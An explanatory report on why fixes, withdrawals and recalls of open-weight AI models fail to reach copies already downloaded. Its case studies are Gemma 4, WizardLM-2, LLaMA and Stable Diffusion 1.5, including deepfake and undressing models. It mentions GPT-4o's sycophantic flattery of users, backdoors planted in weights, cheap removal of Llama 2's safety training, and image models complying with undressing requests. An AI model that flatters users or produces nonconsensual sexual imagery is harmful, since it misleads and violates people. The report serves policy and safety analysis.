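# Fixing AI models after their weights are public: what updates, lineage records and recalls can reach

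## What happens to a released model when its developer fixes it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download it, run it and change it. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. The model uses them to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A hosted model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on a hosted model.

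When somebody finds a fault in a hosted model, the developer corrects it on its own servers, and customers get the corrected model with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can correct its own file too, but the copies on other people's disks stay as they were, and so do the altered versions that others have published. Developers and regulators have a few tools for dealing with these copies. Version numbers let a holder see that a newer file exists. Lineage records show which models were made from which, so an investigator can trace where a fault may have spread. A recall is an attempt to take copies out of use. How far each tool reaches depends on how people store and alter models.

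### What a download leaves on the disk

Gemma 4 31B, for example, is one of a family of open-weight models from Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page lists 30.7 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people copy, change and republish the model. At 16 bits per weight, the download is about 61 gigabytes. Users can download the files and start the model with one or two commands, and it can then run with no connection to Google.

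People usually download such files from a hosting platform, a site that stores models. Hugging Face is a large one, and its download software keeps local copies in a fixed layout, described in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. Each model gets a folder, which holds the files under names computed from their contents, a "snapshot" for every version the user has fetched, and a short text file recording which version the label "main" pointed to at the last download. If Google changes the model and the user's program asks for the latest version, the software fetches the new files and keeps the old ones. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, cached files "are never deleted from your local directory", so the user has to remove them. A program that asks for a particular version by its 40-character identifier will keep loading that version indefinitely. Careful engineers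 do this on purpose, so that a supplier's update cannot unexpectedly change their product.

Many holders have only a derivative, a model made from another model's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds. The simplest is a quantization, a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. According to Unsloth's *Gemma 4* guide, the 31B model needs 34 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight and 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, little enough for a good home computer. The compressed file holds different numbers from the original, so when the original changes, somebody has to run the conversion again.

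A fine-tune takes more work to correct. Its maker has changed the base model's weights by training it further on new data, such as medical notes. The original fault may persist, weaken or change form. Correcting the base model does not fix the fine-tune until its maker repeats the training on the corrected version or finds a way to transfer the correction. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging. Anyone redoing it with a corrected model needs the merge recipe and all the other parent models.

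An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user loads together with a base model. In principle it is the easiest derivative to correct, since the user can replace the base model and keep the adapter. But the maker trained the adapter on one exact set of base weights, which is why the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) list the exact base model and revision among the things its publisher must document. The adapter may not work as before on a different revision, so somebody has to test it.

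### A fix on the company's servers and a fix in public

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the repair. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

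OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update for free users first and then for paying users, according to a post of 29 April by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. None of them had to install anything or even know there was a problem, because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the machines that ran the new one.

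The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that in July 2026 Google fixed errors in tool calling, the feature through which the model starts external programs, and reduced the number of answers that broke off too early. The case is useful because hardly anyone had a reason to keep these faults. Google replaced the files for every size of the model but kept the name "Gemma 4" for all of them. Users objected that the new version should have had its own number, such as 4.1. Their objection was reasonable, because two people who both have "Gemma 4 31B" may now have different files and can't tell from the name.

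At least part of the repair seems to have been in the chat template, a small text file that sets how software lays out a conversation before the model processes it. A proposal for a further correction, posted on Hugging Face, refers to a change that Google made on 15 July. Google's own pages had the repair from that date, but the compressed copies did not, because other people publish them and Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in separate repositories. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (localbench) compared 53 quantized files of the 31B model from only four uploaders. The change logs of one redistributor, danielhanchen (2026), show Google's new template in the compressed copy of the small E4B model on 17 July, two days after Google's change, and in the compressed copy of the 31B model on 18 July.

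Even at that speed, the correction reached only the redistributor's page. Anyone who had downloaded the compressed file in June still had the June version. Updating the program that runs the model would not necessarily help, because these files can carry the template inside them. A contributor to the forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* warned users of this and told them to download the model again. The repair was also incomplete, as the proposal on Hugging Face describes a case in which the template still dropped earlier reasoning that the model needed, and offers a one-line change to fix it. With each such correction, redistributors have to update their files and users have to download them again.

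So Google can update the files in its own repository, but it can't change or disable copies elsewhere, and it has no full list of who holds which version. Its *Gemma 4* collection page shows 12.5 million downloads for the instruction-tuned 31B model. One automated system can download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of people, but it gives an idea of the scale. Google's *Gemma 4* launch post also directs people to Kaggle and Ollama for the weights.

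*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI could not take back gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

### The four steps between a fix and a copy

An *update* is the publication of a corrected version, which holders may or may not download. In a *withdrawal*, the developer or platform takes the files down to stop further distribution, but existing copies remain. A *recall* takes copies that have already been distributed out of use. European product law also uses "recall" for goods already in consumers' hands. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o achieved all three in one operation. With open weights, each requires separate action, and a developer who has published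 an update and withdrawn the old files has not yet begun a recall.

For a fix to reach a copy on somebody else's disk, four things have to happen.

1. The holder learns that there is a fix. On Hugging Face a publisher can fill in a field named "new_version", and the old model's page then shows a link to its successor. People who visit the page will see the link. People who downloaded the file last year and never went back will not.

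2. Somebody establishes that this copy has the fault. For an untouched download this is easy, because identical files have identical hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) and the holder can compare them. A quantization or a fine-tune has different contents and therefore a different hash. Its holder depends on a lineage record, and on Hugging Face that record is normally what the uploader chose to declare.

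3. The holder replaces the copy. For a derivative this may mean waiting until its maker has redone the work. A business will also want to test the new version before its customers meet it, and experience with ordinary software shows that many holders put off even urgent fixes.

4. Nothing brings the old version back. The old files may still be in the local store, in a backup or on a mirror, which is a copy of the model's files kept on another account or site. A program may ask for the old version by its identifier. Somebody may publish a new fine-tune next month that starts from the uncorrected base.

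If each success rate counts only the copies that got through the step before, the share of copies that end up fixed is their product:

$$\text{share fixed} = p_{\text{notified}} \times p_{\text{identified}} \times p_{\text{replaced}} \times p_{\text{not restored}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 copies of a faulty model. Word of the fix reaches the holders of 600 copies (60%), who correctly recognise 420 of them (70%) as faulty. They replace 210 (half), and 90% of the replacements stay in place. That leaves 189 copies fixed, fewer than one in five, although every step had a success rate of at least 50%. With perfect lineage records, the holders would recognise every faulty copy they heard about, and the total would rise to 270. The other 730 copies would remain unfixed, because better records directly improve only the recognition rate.

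The formula treats all copies alike, but a copy in a company's customer service system may answer a million people, while a copy on a student's laptop may answer just one person. Telephoning ten holders whose copies serve many people could therefore protect more people than a notice that reaches half of all holders. The formula also assumes that the fix works, but the Gemma template shows that a first fix may not.

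### Faults that holders want gone and abilities they want to keep

More seriously, the third rate depends on what the holder wants. Some hazards hurt the person who runs the model, such as a bug that garbles its output or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in the weights and that a particular input sets off. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build an open-weight model into their own systems inherit such flaws. Once these developers know about a flaw, they have good reason to install the fix. Other hazards are capabilities that some holders downloaded the model to get, such as help with a cyberattack or the production of sexual images of real people without their consent. Those holders will use a notice of a safety fix to decide which version to keep.

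The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, made much the same distinction in its 2024 report on open-weight models. In the section *Public Safety*, it judged that security weaknesses a model can bring into the software around it are easier to prevent when the deployer does not want them than when the deployer means to exploit them. It also cited a 2023 experiment in which stripping the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights cost less than $200. A holder who wants the hazard can therefore install the corrected file and then undo the correction, so failures at the fourth step can be deliberate as well as accidental.

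In OpenAI's trials before the release, the small group of users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, and the company released it partly for that reason. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, some of the people that version served worst might well have kept it instead of switching to the fixed one.

What counts as success also depends on whether a fault harms the people who hold the model or is something they want to keep. If it harms them, each replaced copy protects someone, so fixing 19% of copies removes 19% of the harm, or more if those copies are heavily used. But if holders want the hazard, one surviving copy that someone is willing to share can supply everyone else looking for it, so the share of copies fixed is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

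Official statements that a release is irreversible mean that not every copy can be withdrawn. The NTIA wrote in 2024 that releasing weights, like releasing any digital data on the internet, "cannot feasibly be reversed". This still holds because it depends on how files spread, not on what a model can do. Other judgements in the same section are out of date. The agency held that no model of the day gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than open sources on the internet did, but by 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues made the same point as the NTIA about copies in 2026: there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", and developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

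When a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face removes a model, some people can no longer easily find a copy. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get the model if anyone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. They don't estimate the size of either group, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, since a good deal of misuse needs a model that is easy to find and comes with instructions, and a withdrawal can take away both even if existing copies remain.

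## WizardLM-2: a model withdrawn after a few hours

In April 2024 a group of Microsoft researchers published a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and took it down within hours. A withdrawal should work best that early, before many people have the files, but two years later people were still downloading copies from other accounts, and companies were selling access to them.

The group belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, and its models were fine-tunes of other companies' open-weight models. The larger of the two it published, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion weights and is based on Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released the week before. The smaller has 7 billion weights and also derives from a Mistral model. According to the model card preserved on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, the group's own evaluation with human judges put the large model only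 slightly behind a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from the previous November, so people had reason to want it regardless of its withdrawal.

### Thirteen hours in April

The group announced the models on X at 15:47 UTC on Monday 15 April 2024 and apologised for the release at 05:10 UTC on Tuesday. These times come from the posts' ID numbers, which encode when each was posted. The first ID is in a link on Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page, and the second is in a link that FavTutor reproduces. The files were removed at some point in the 13 hours and 23 minutes between the posts. The release blog was still online at 22:12 UTC on Monday, when the Internet Archive saved a copy, but the files may have been removed before the blog was. A re-uploaded model card on Hugging Face links to the archived copy.

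Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) excerpts a report by The Information that says the model was published on Tuesday. That seems to be a mistake, since it was still Monday even in Beijing (23:47) when the announcement went out.

In its apology, which Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces, the group said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. It said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar text, and was now completing the test quickly. A Microsoft employee told The Information that the company's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether the model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

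404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the files before Microsoft withdrew the model and had put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for paying customers, described a surge of interest from Reddit users who wanted the model because they presumed it was toxic.

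News of the withdrawal reached at least some of the people who held copies. Under one re-upload of the 7B model, a user asked whether this was the one Microsoft had taken down over the "toxicity check". The uploaders confirmed that it was and said who had the larger model (WesPro, in *Question*). These holders had completed the first two of the four steps from a fix to a copy, because they knew of the problem and could identify the model. They could not take the third step because Microsoft had not published a tested replacement.

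### Copies of copies

An account named lucyknada put the 7B model back on Hugging Face. Another account, dreamgen, duplicated that repository, according to the file history on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-7B* page. By 2026 the hosting company Featherless was running dreamgen's copy for its customers, according to Featherless' *WizardLM 2 7B* (2024). Removing lucyknada's upload would not have affected either of the later copies. A third account published the model as Hugging Face's *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, so a platform could not have relied on names alone to remove every copy.

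On 26 April, eleven days after the release, ethanc8 (2024) noted in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* that the group's older models had also disappeared from its page. They collected links to mirrors, asked anyone with the files on a hard disk to upload them, and warned that they had not checked whether the mirrors matched the originals.

As that warning suggests, withdrawing a model makes copies of it harder to verify. When a developer's repository disappears, so do the official hashes that people could use to check a copy. People can still compare the mirrors with one another, and agreement among several independent uploads is decent evidence that a copy is genuine, but a newcomer has no official file to compare them with to detect tampering. A developer could avoid this by removing the weights but leaving their hashes on the page, along with the reason for the withdrawal.

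### What remained in 2026

The main re-upload of the 8x22B model, by an account named alpindale, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Ollama, which packages models to run easily on home computers, had its own compressed copies. Its counter showed 364,600 downloads thirteen months after the upload and 615,400 in April 2026, so about 40% of the downloads came after the first thirteen months. As with Gemma, these figures count downloads rather than people.

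Several companies also ran the model on their own servers, so customers could use it without downloading anything. OctoAI had it online at about the time Microsoft took it down, and kept it there as an "experimental" model named "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Novita AI also offered it, and its instructions include a sample answer dated November 2024. AI SDK's *DeepInfra Provider* page lists it among the popular models on DeepInfra, another host. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) shows that the company ran alpindale's copy in 2026.

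OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to such hosts, still sold access to the model in October 2026, at $0.62 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), no provider has served the model there since 18 November 2026, two years and seven months after the withdrawal. The page gives no reason, but the most likely one is loss of demand, since newer models had long overtaken WizardLM-2, which ranked only 240th in weekly use on OpenRouter earlier that year. Any host that still has the weights could serve it again.

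In 2026, OpenRouter correctly listed the model under Microsoft's name and described it as "Microsoft AI's most advanced Wizard model", but did not mention that Microsoft had withdrawn it. Ollama's description also credits Microsoft without mentioning the withdrawal.

Microsoft does not appear to have published the test results or an official re-release. In April 2024, Windows Report expected a re-release but gave no date for it in *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. In July 2024 the group announced a new paper that drew on WizardLM-2's training data, but its post mentions neither the test nor a re-release. Late that year, the group's *WizardLM Team* page on Hugging Face again offered ten of its older models, but not WizardLM-2. The group's other Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, had no public models in June 2026.

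### The test that OctoAI ran

Instead of waiting for Microsoft, OctoAI had the large model tested within days by Vijil, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems. Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to each of three models and used a separate toxicity-detection model to judge the answers. The prompts came from a public benchmark, an AI model built to write attacks, and human experts. The table gives the number of failed answers, calculated from the pass rates OctoAI published.

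| Type of prompt | Prompts sent | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B (base model) | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 35 | 244 | 46 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 204 | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 202 | 32 |
| Attacks on identity | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 10 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 70 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit text | 1,000 | 7 | 63 | 5 |
| Threats | 1,000 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
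| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation of a text | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

WizardLM-2 did much better than its base model. On the prompts meant to draw insults, it failed 35 times in 1,000, compared with 244 for the base model. It did worse only on the adversarial attacks, by two failures in 50 prompts, which is too few to conclude much from.

OctoAI's overall pass rates were 98.33% for WizardLM-2, 89.46% for the base model and 92.93% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model that was already very popular. The first two figures are averages of the pass rates on the nine tests. The same calculation gives 98.49% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, so the published 92.93% looks like an error. By the recalculated average, WizardLM-2 was about as clean as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, although OctoAI's summary suggests it was clearly cleaner.

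Both companies had something to sell, and the test covers only offensive language. It doesn't measure whether the model would help someone write malware or plan an attack, which Microsoft's board may also have wanted to know. Vijil didn't test the 7B version either. Still, the evidence on toxicity, the property named in the apology, is reassuring. The base model, Mixtral 8x22B, also remained available after the withdrawal, so anyone who wanted toxic text could download it and get more than WizardLM-2 produced.

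The researchers skipped a required check, but nobody has shown that it would have found anything serious, and neither 404 Media nor the later accounts trace any harm to the model. The download counts therefore measure how well copies survive, not how much damage a withdrawn model does. They may also overstate survival for a model with a proven fault. The missing test gave OctoAI and the other hosts little reason to drop the model, but they would have had a strong commercial reason if Microsoft had announced that the weights contained a backdoor.

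### A licence that Microsoft could not take back

Microsoft's group had published the models under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Google also uses for Gemma 4. People who republish the files have to pass on the licence and keep certain notices. Their permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", except that anyone who sues over patents can lose the patent rights it grants. Microsoft could stop offering the files, but people who already had them could lawfully keep sharing them, and anyone who received a copy got the same permission.

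That would have undermined a copyright claim against the re-uploaders. In the United States, a copyright owner can send a platform a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. GitHub's guidance lists having a licence as one ground for a counter-notice. The platform then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has gone to court, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

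If its rules required the safety board's approval, Microsoft could have argued that the researchers had no power to grant the licence. But their announcement linked to a collection under Microsoft's own Hugging Face account, so outsiders had good reason to think the release was official. Microsoft does not seem to have tried the argument. Apache 2.0 also gives no general right to use a company's trade names, so Microsoft might have objected to some of the copies' names. Uploaders would then have renamed their copies, as one had already done.

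Microsoft could only have asked for the copies to be removed, but Hugging Face could have removed them under its own rules, since the licence did not oblige anyone to host the model. Platforms sometimes remove derivatives that are legal to copy.

### LLaMA, where Meta kept the right to object

A year earlier, Meta had lost control of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. From 24 February 2023, it offered them to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence that did not allow open redistribution. A week later, a user of the 4chan message board posted a torrent, a link that lets people download a file from one another's computers. Others soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

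Meta began sending takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared one of them and cautioned users against uploading the weights. The best-documented request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. In it, Meta named one GitHub repository, llama-dl, and stated that most or all of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) infringed in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

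This is far more than Microsoft could have demanded over WizardLM-2, and it worked quickly because GitHub keeps a record of which repositories are forks of which. But the record covers only copies made with GitHub's fork function. It omits files that people downloaded and uploaded again, as well as the torrents, which CyberScoop found easily available.

The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice with GitHub, arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored llama-dl, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. So no court decided whether a company can own copyright in a model's weights, and developers who rely on takedown notices still face that uncertainty. In June 2023 two US senators complained that the full model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" within days of its release (Office of Senator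 Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023)).

Meta's licence had more effect on people who wanted to keep a good relationship with the company. Researchers at Stanford University held back the weights of Alpaca, their instruction-following fine-tune of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta. The licence therefore delayed a derivative before anyone could copy it. The people sharing the torrent had already ignored the licence, and Meta's notices to GitHub did not remove the copies on their disks.

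## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the deepfake models built on it

Surviving copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions, matter a great deal. The model's many users include people who make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. Surviving copies of WizardLM-2 matter little because nobody has traced any harm to that model.

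The New York company Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022. According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, Runway built on earlier work with a research group in Munich, and the company Stability AI supplied the computing power. With several organisations involved, outsiders could not easily tell who was entitled to release the model. In the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*, users discuss a takedown request against Runway's upload, and one calls the upload a "pirated copy". The sender later withdrew the request, and the model stayed up for almost two years.

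### The users who stayed with 1.5

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, barely three months after the public first saw Stable Diffusion (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a filter attached to a finished model, which a user can switch off in seconds. To restore a missing ability, a user has to collect pictures and train the model further.

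Users complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was worse than 1.5 at generating nudity and at imitating particular artists. Many suspected that Stability AI had removed the artists' pictures from the training data as well, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge (2022) that it had not. Some people may therefore have kept using 1.5 for reasons other than pornography.

Many people who wanted to generate explicit images kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the filtered versions came out. A year later, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found that 1.5 was still the most popular model for such images and attributed this to dissatisfaction with the filtered versions.

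Downloads from Civitai, a website where people share image models and adapters, provide more evidence. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the site's 30 most downloaded adapters as of January 2025. At least 22 are for version 1.5, and none is for 2.0. The list uses lifetime totals, which favour older adapters, but 2.0 came out only about a month after 1.5.

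Several of the 22 adapters are openly pornographic, while others correct badly drawn hands or add detail. Since adapters depend on their base model, a user who moved to Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have had to give up their favourite ones. This would discourage even people with no interest in sexual images from switching. A developer who wants holders to adopt a safer version therefore has to consider the adapters too.

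### Child abuse images in the training data

The developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on part of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web. The nonprofit LAION compiled the list with money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel compared the images with databases of known abuse material using cryptographic hashes and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. Cryptographic hashes, which are also used to identify model files, match only identical copies. PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint from how a picture looks, so it can also recognise a resized copy. To find material not yet in the databases, he then searched for pictures that resembled the matches and ran classifiers, programs that estimate what a picture shows.

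The researchers did not look at the abuse images themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. They found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers warned that the true number is probably higher, according to a Forbes article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

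Even so, 3,226 images is fewer than one in 1.5 million. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on the model's output, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly. But he pointed out that a model can also combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. Thorn likewise lists the mixture of explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children among the reasons 1.5 is so dangerous. Deleting the 3,226 images and retraining the model would therefore not have been enough. The researchers suggested that developers who train a model on erotic images should leave out material depicting children. For 2.0, Stability AI had instead filtered out the sexual images.

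Thiel's report recommended that models based on 1.5 without added safety measures be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted by Courthouse News. In the terms used here, that is a withdrawal, not a recall. Thiel went further on training sets derived from LAION-5B, advising most people who held them to delete them or have them cleaned.

LAION took its datasets offline that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The cleaned version helps developers who train new models on it, but it did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights were already trained. LAION also could correct only its own list, not the image collections that other people had already downloaded.

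### Runway takes down the official copy

The official copy of 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's recommendation. Runway removed it at the end of August 2024 and called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Questions from two AI safety experts may have been another reason for the removal. They had been asking Hugging Face and Civitai why they hosted the model, and they wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that the removal seemed to be a response. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down, and Runway did not reply.

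Whatever the reason for the takedown, Runway's statement gave people who had copies of the model no safety reason to delete them. In the Hugging Face thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others that the repository was gone and advised them to use another. This was practical advice for anyone whose program had stopped working, and it directed them to re-uploaded copies.

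Civitai also still hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives. It told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse, although the Stanford researchers and Thorn had published such evidence more than a year earlier.

Download figures from Hugging Face give a rough idea of what the removal changed. In the month before it, people and programs downloaded 1.5 more than six million times, more than any other image generator on the platform. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that downloads were still above three million a month at about the start of 2025, although the official repository no longer existed.

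Downloads may have fallen by about half, but it's hard to say how much of the drop Runway's removal of the model caused. Flux, a strong competitor, came out the same month. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address also stopped working until somebody edited the address, and some of the lost downloads may have come from old scripts that nobody repaired. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Neither platform seems to have banned the model since, so copies very probably remain available on both.

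The removal had no visible effect on offenders in dark-web communities. In November 2024, Thorn reported that their most popular tools for generating abuse images were still models based on 1.5 that had been further trained on explicit images of adults. Some offenders had also trained adapters on real abuse images.

### Adapters that depict real people

Stable Diffusion can draw some celebrities on its own, but it can't draw the likeness of most private people. To depict a particular person reliably, someone trains an adapter on photographs of them. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted these adapters using the names, tags, descriptions and download counts of publicly downloadable models, without generating any pictures.

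The researchers first collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Despite the tag, some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

The researchers then took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names identified them as versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, leaving out rarely used ones. They judged from each model's name and description whether it was made to depict an identifiable person.

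| Base model | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The models for Flux outnumbered those for Stable Diffusion, although Flux had been available for only a few months. Even if withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 had removed every copy in August 2024, the people who made these adapters could have trained new ones for Flux. Many creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, so repeating the work would take little effort.

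Some deepfake models are not sexual, and a model's tags don't prove how people use it. Creators tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators concealed the models' purpose to stay within the platforms' rules. The researchers could not count adapters that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

Wagner and Cetinic found nearly the same number of models using a different method. They counted the adapters carrying Civitai's own "person of interest" marker and found 33,804, about 15% of those on the site. They then used three language models to identify 8,243 different people. This is probably an undercount, because they included a person only when at least two of the language models gave the same name and country.

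### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed adapters of real people but banned sexual pictures of them from its site. The rule had little effect on what people did on their own computers. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how they could download one adapter for a person and another for a sexual act and use them together.

On 22 May, about five months after Hawkins and colleagues had finished their count, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even inoffensive ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) cites new laws in the United States and Europe, but the more immediate reason was that a payment company had just cut the site off. Civitai wrote that it had to complete the change that week to continue talks with possible replacements. The ban went further than Civitai's earlier rules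 because the company could not take card payments without it.

Civitai had tightened its rules earlier that month, so some users expected more removals and organised an archive on Discord. But the site hid many models from everyone except their uploaders sooner than the archivists had planned for, and one of them said that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. In a Telegram group for non-consensual pornography, a prolific creator complained that the removal "really affect me". A platform that intends to delete dangerous files evidently does better to hide them before explaining why, so that users have less time to copy them.

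The archivists uploaded their saved copies to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, and that more than 5,000 of them had reappeared there. Other sites and private disks will hold more. The uploaders gave the files names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People found the files through a separate website the archivists had built.

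Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions and was still hosting the models more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hawkins and colleagues quote a Hugging Face ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all the adapters. 404 Media, however, read the policy as not explicitly forbidding models of real people.

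In an earlier case, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, citing impersonation without consent as one reason. The platform kept similar models of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports. Hugging Face could therefore delete models of real people, but it did so inconsistently.

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face's own servers

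By 2026 a user no longer needed an adapter for each person, because newer image-editing models can alter a single photograph of somebody on request. Many of these models run in "Spaces", small and often free applications on Hugging Face that work in a web browser without any download.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests of these Spaces by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. On 25 June 2026, the nonprofit collected up to a hundred of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. It used a language model to search the source code of those that produce images or video for any checks on inputs or outputs. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's request or picture.

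A missing check matters more if the underlying model can produce such images, so the researchers tested nine models that powered the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model a single plain request to undress a person in a photograph, using an AI-generated person to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the big hosted services, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, refuse requests like this.

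The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, and an AI classifier judged 73% of them to be sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the visitor's picture, and 6.7% (about 50) concerned a minor.

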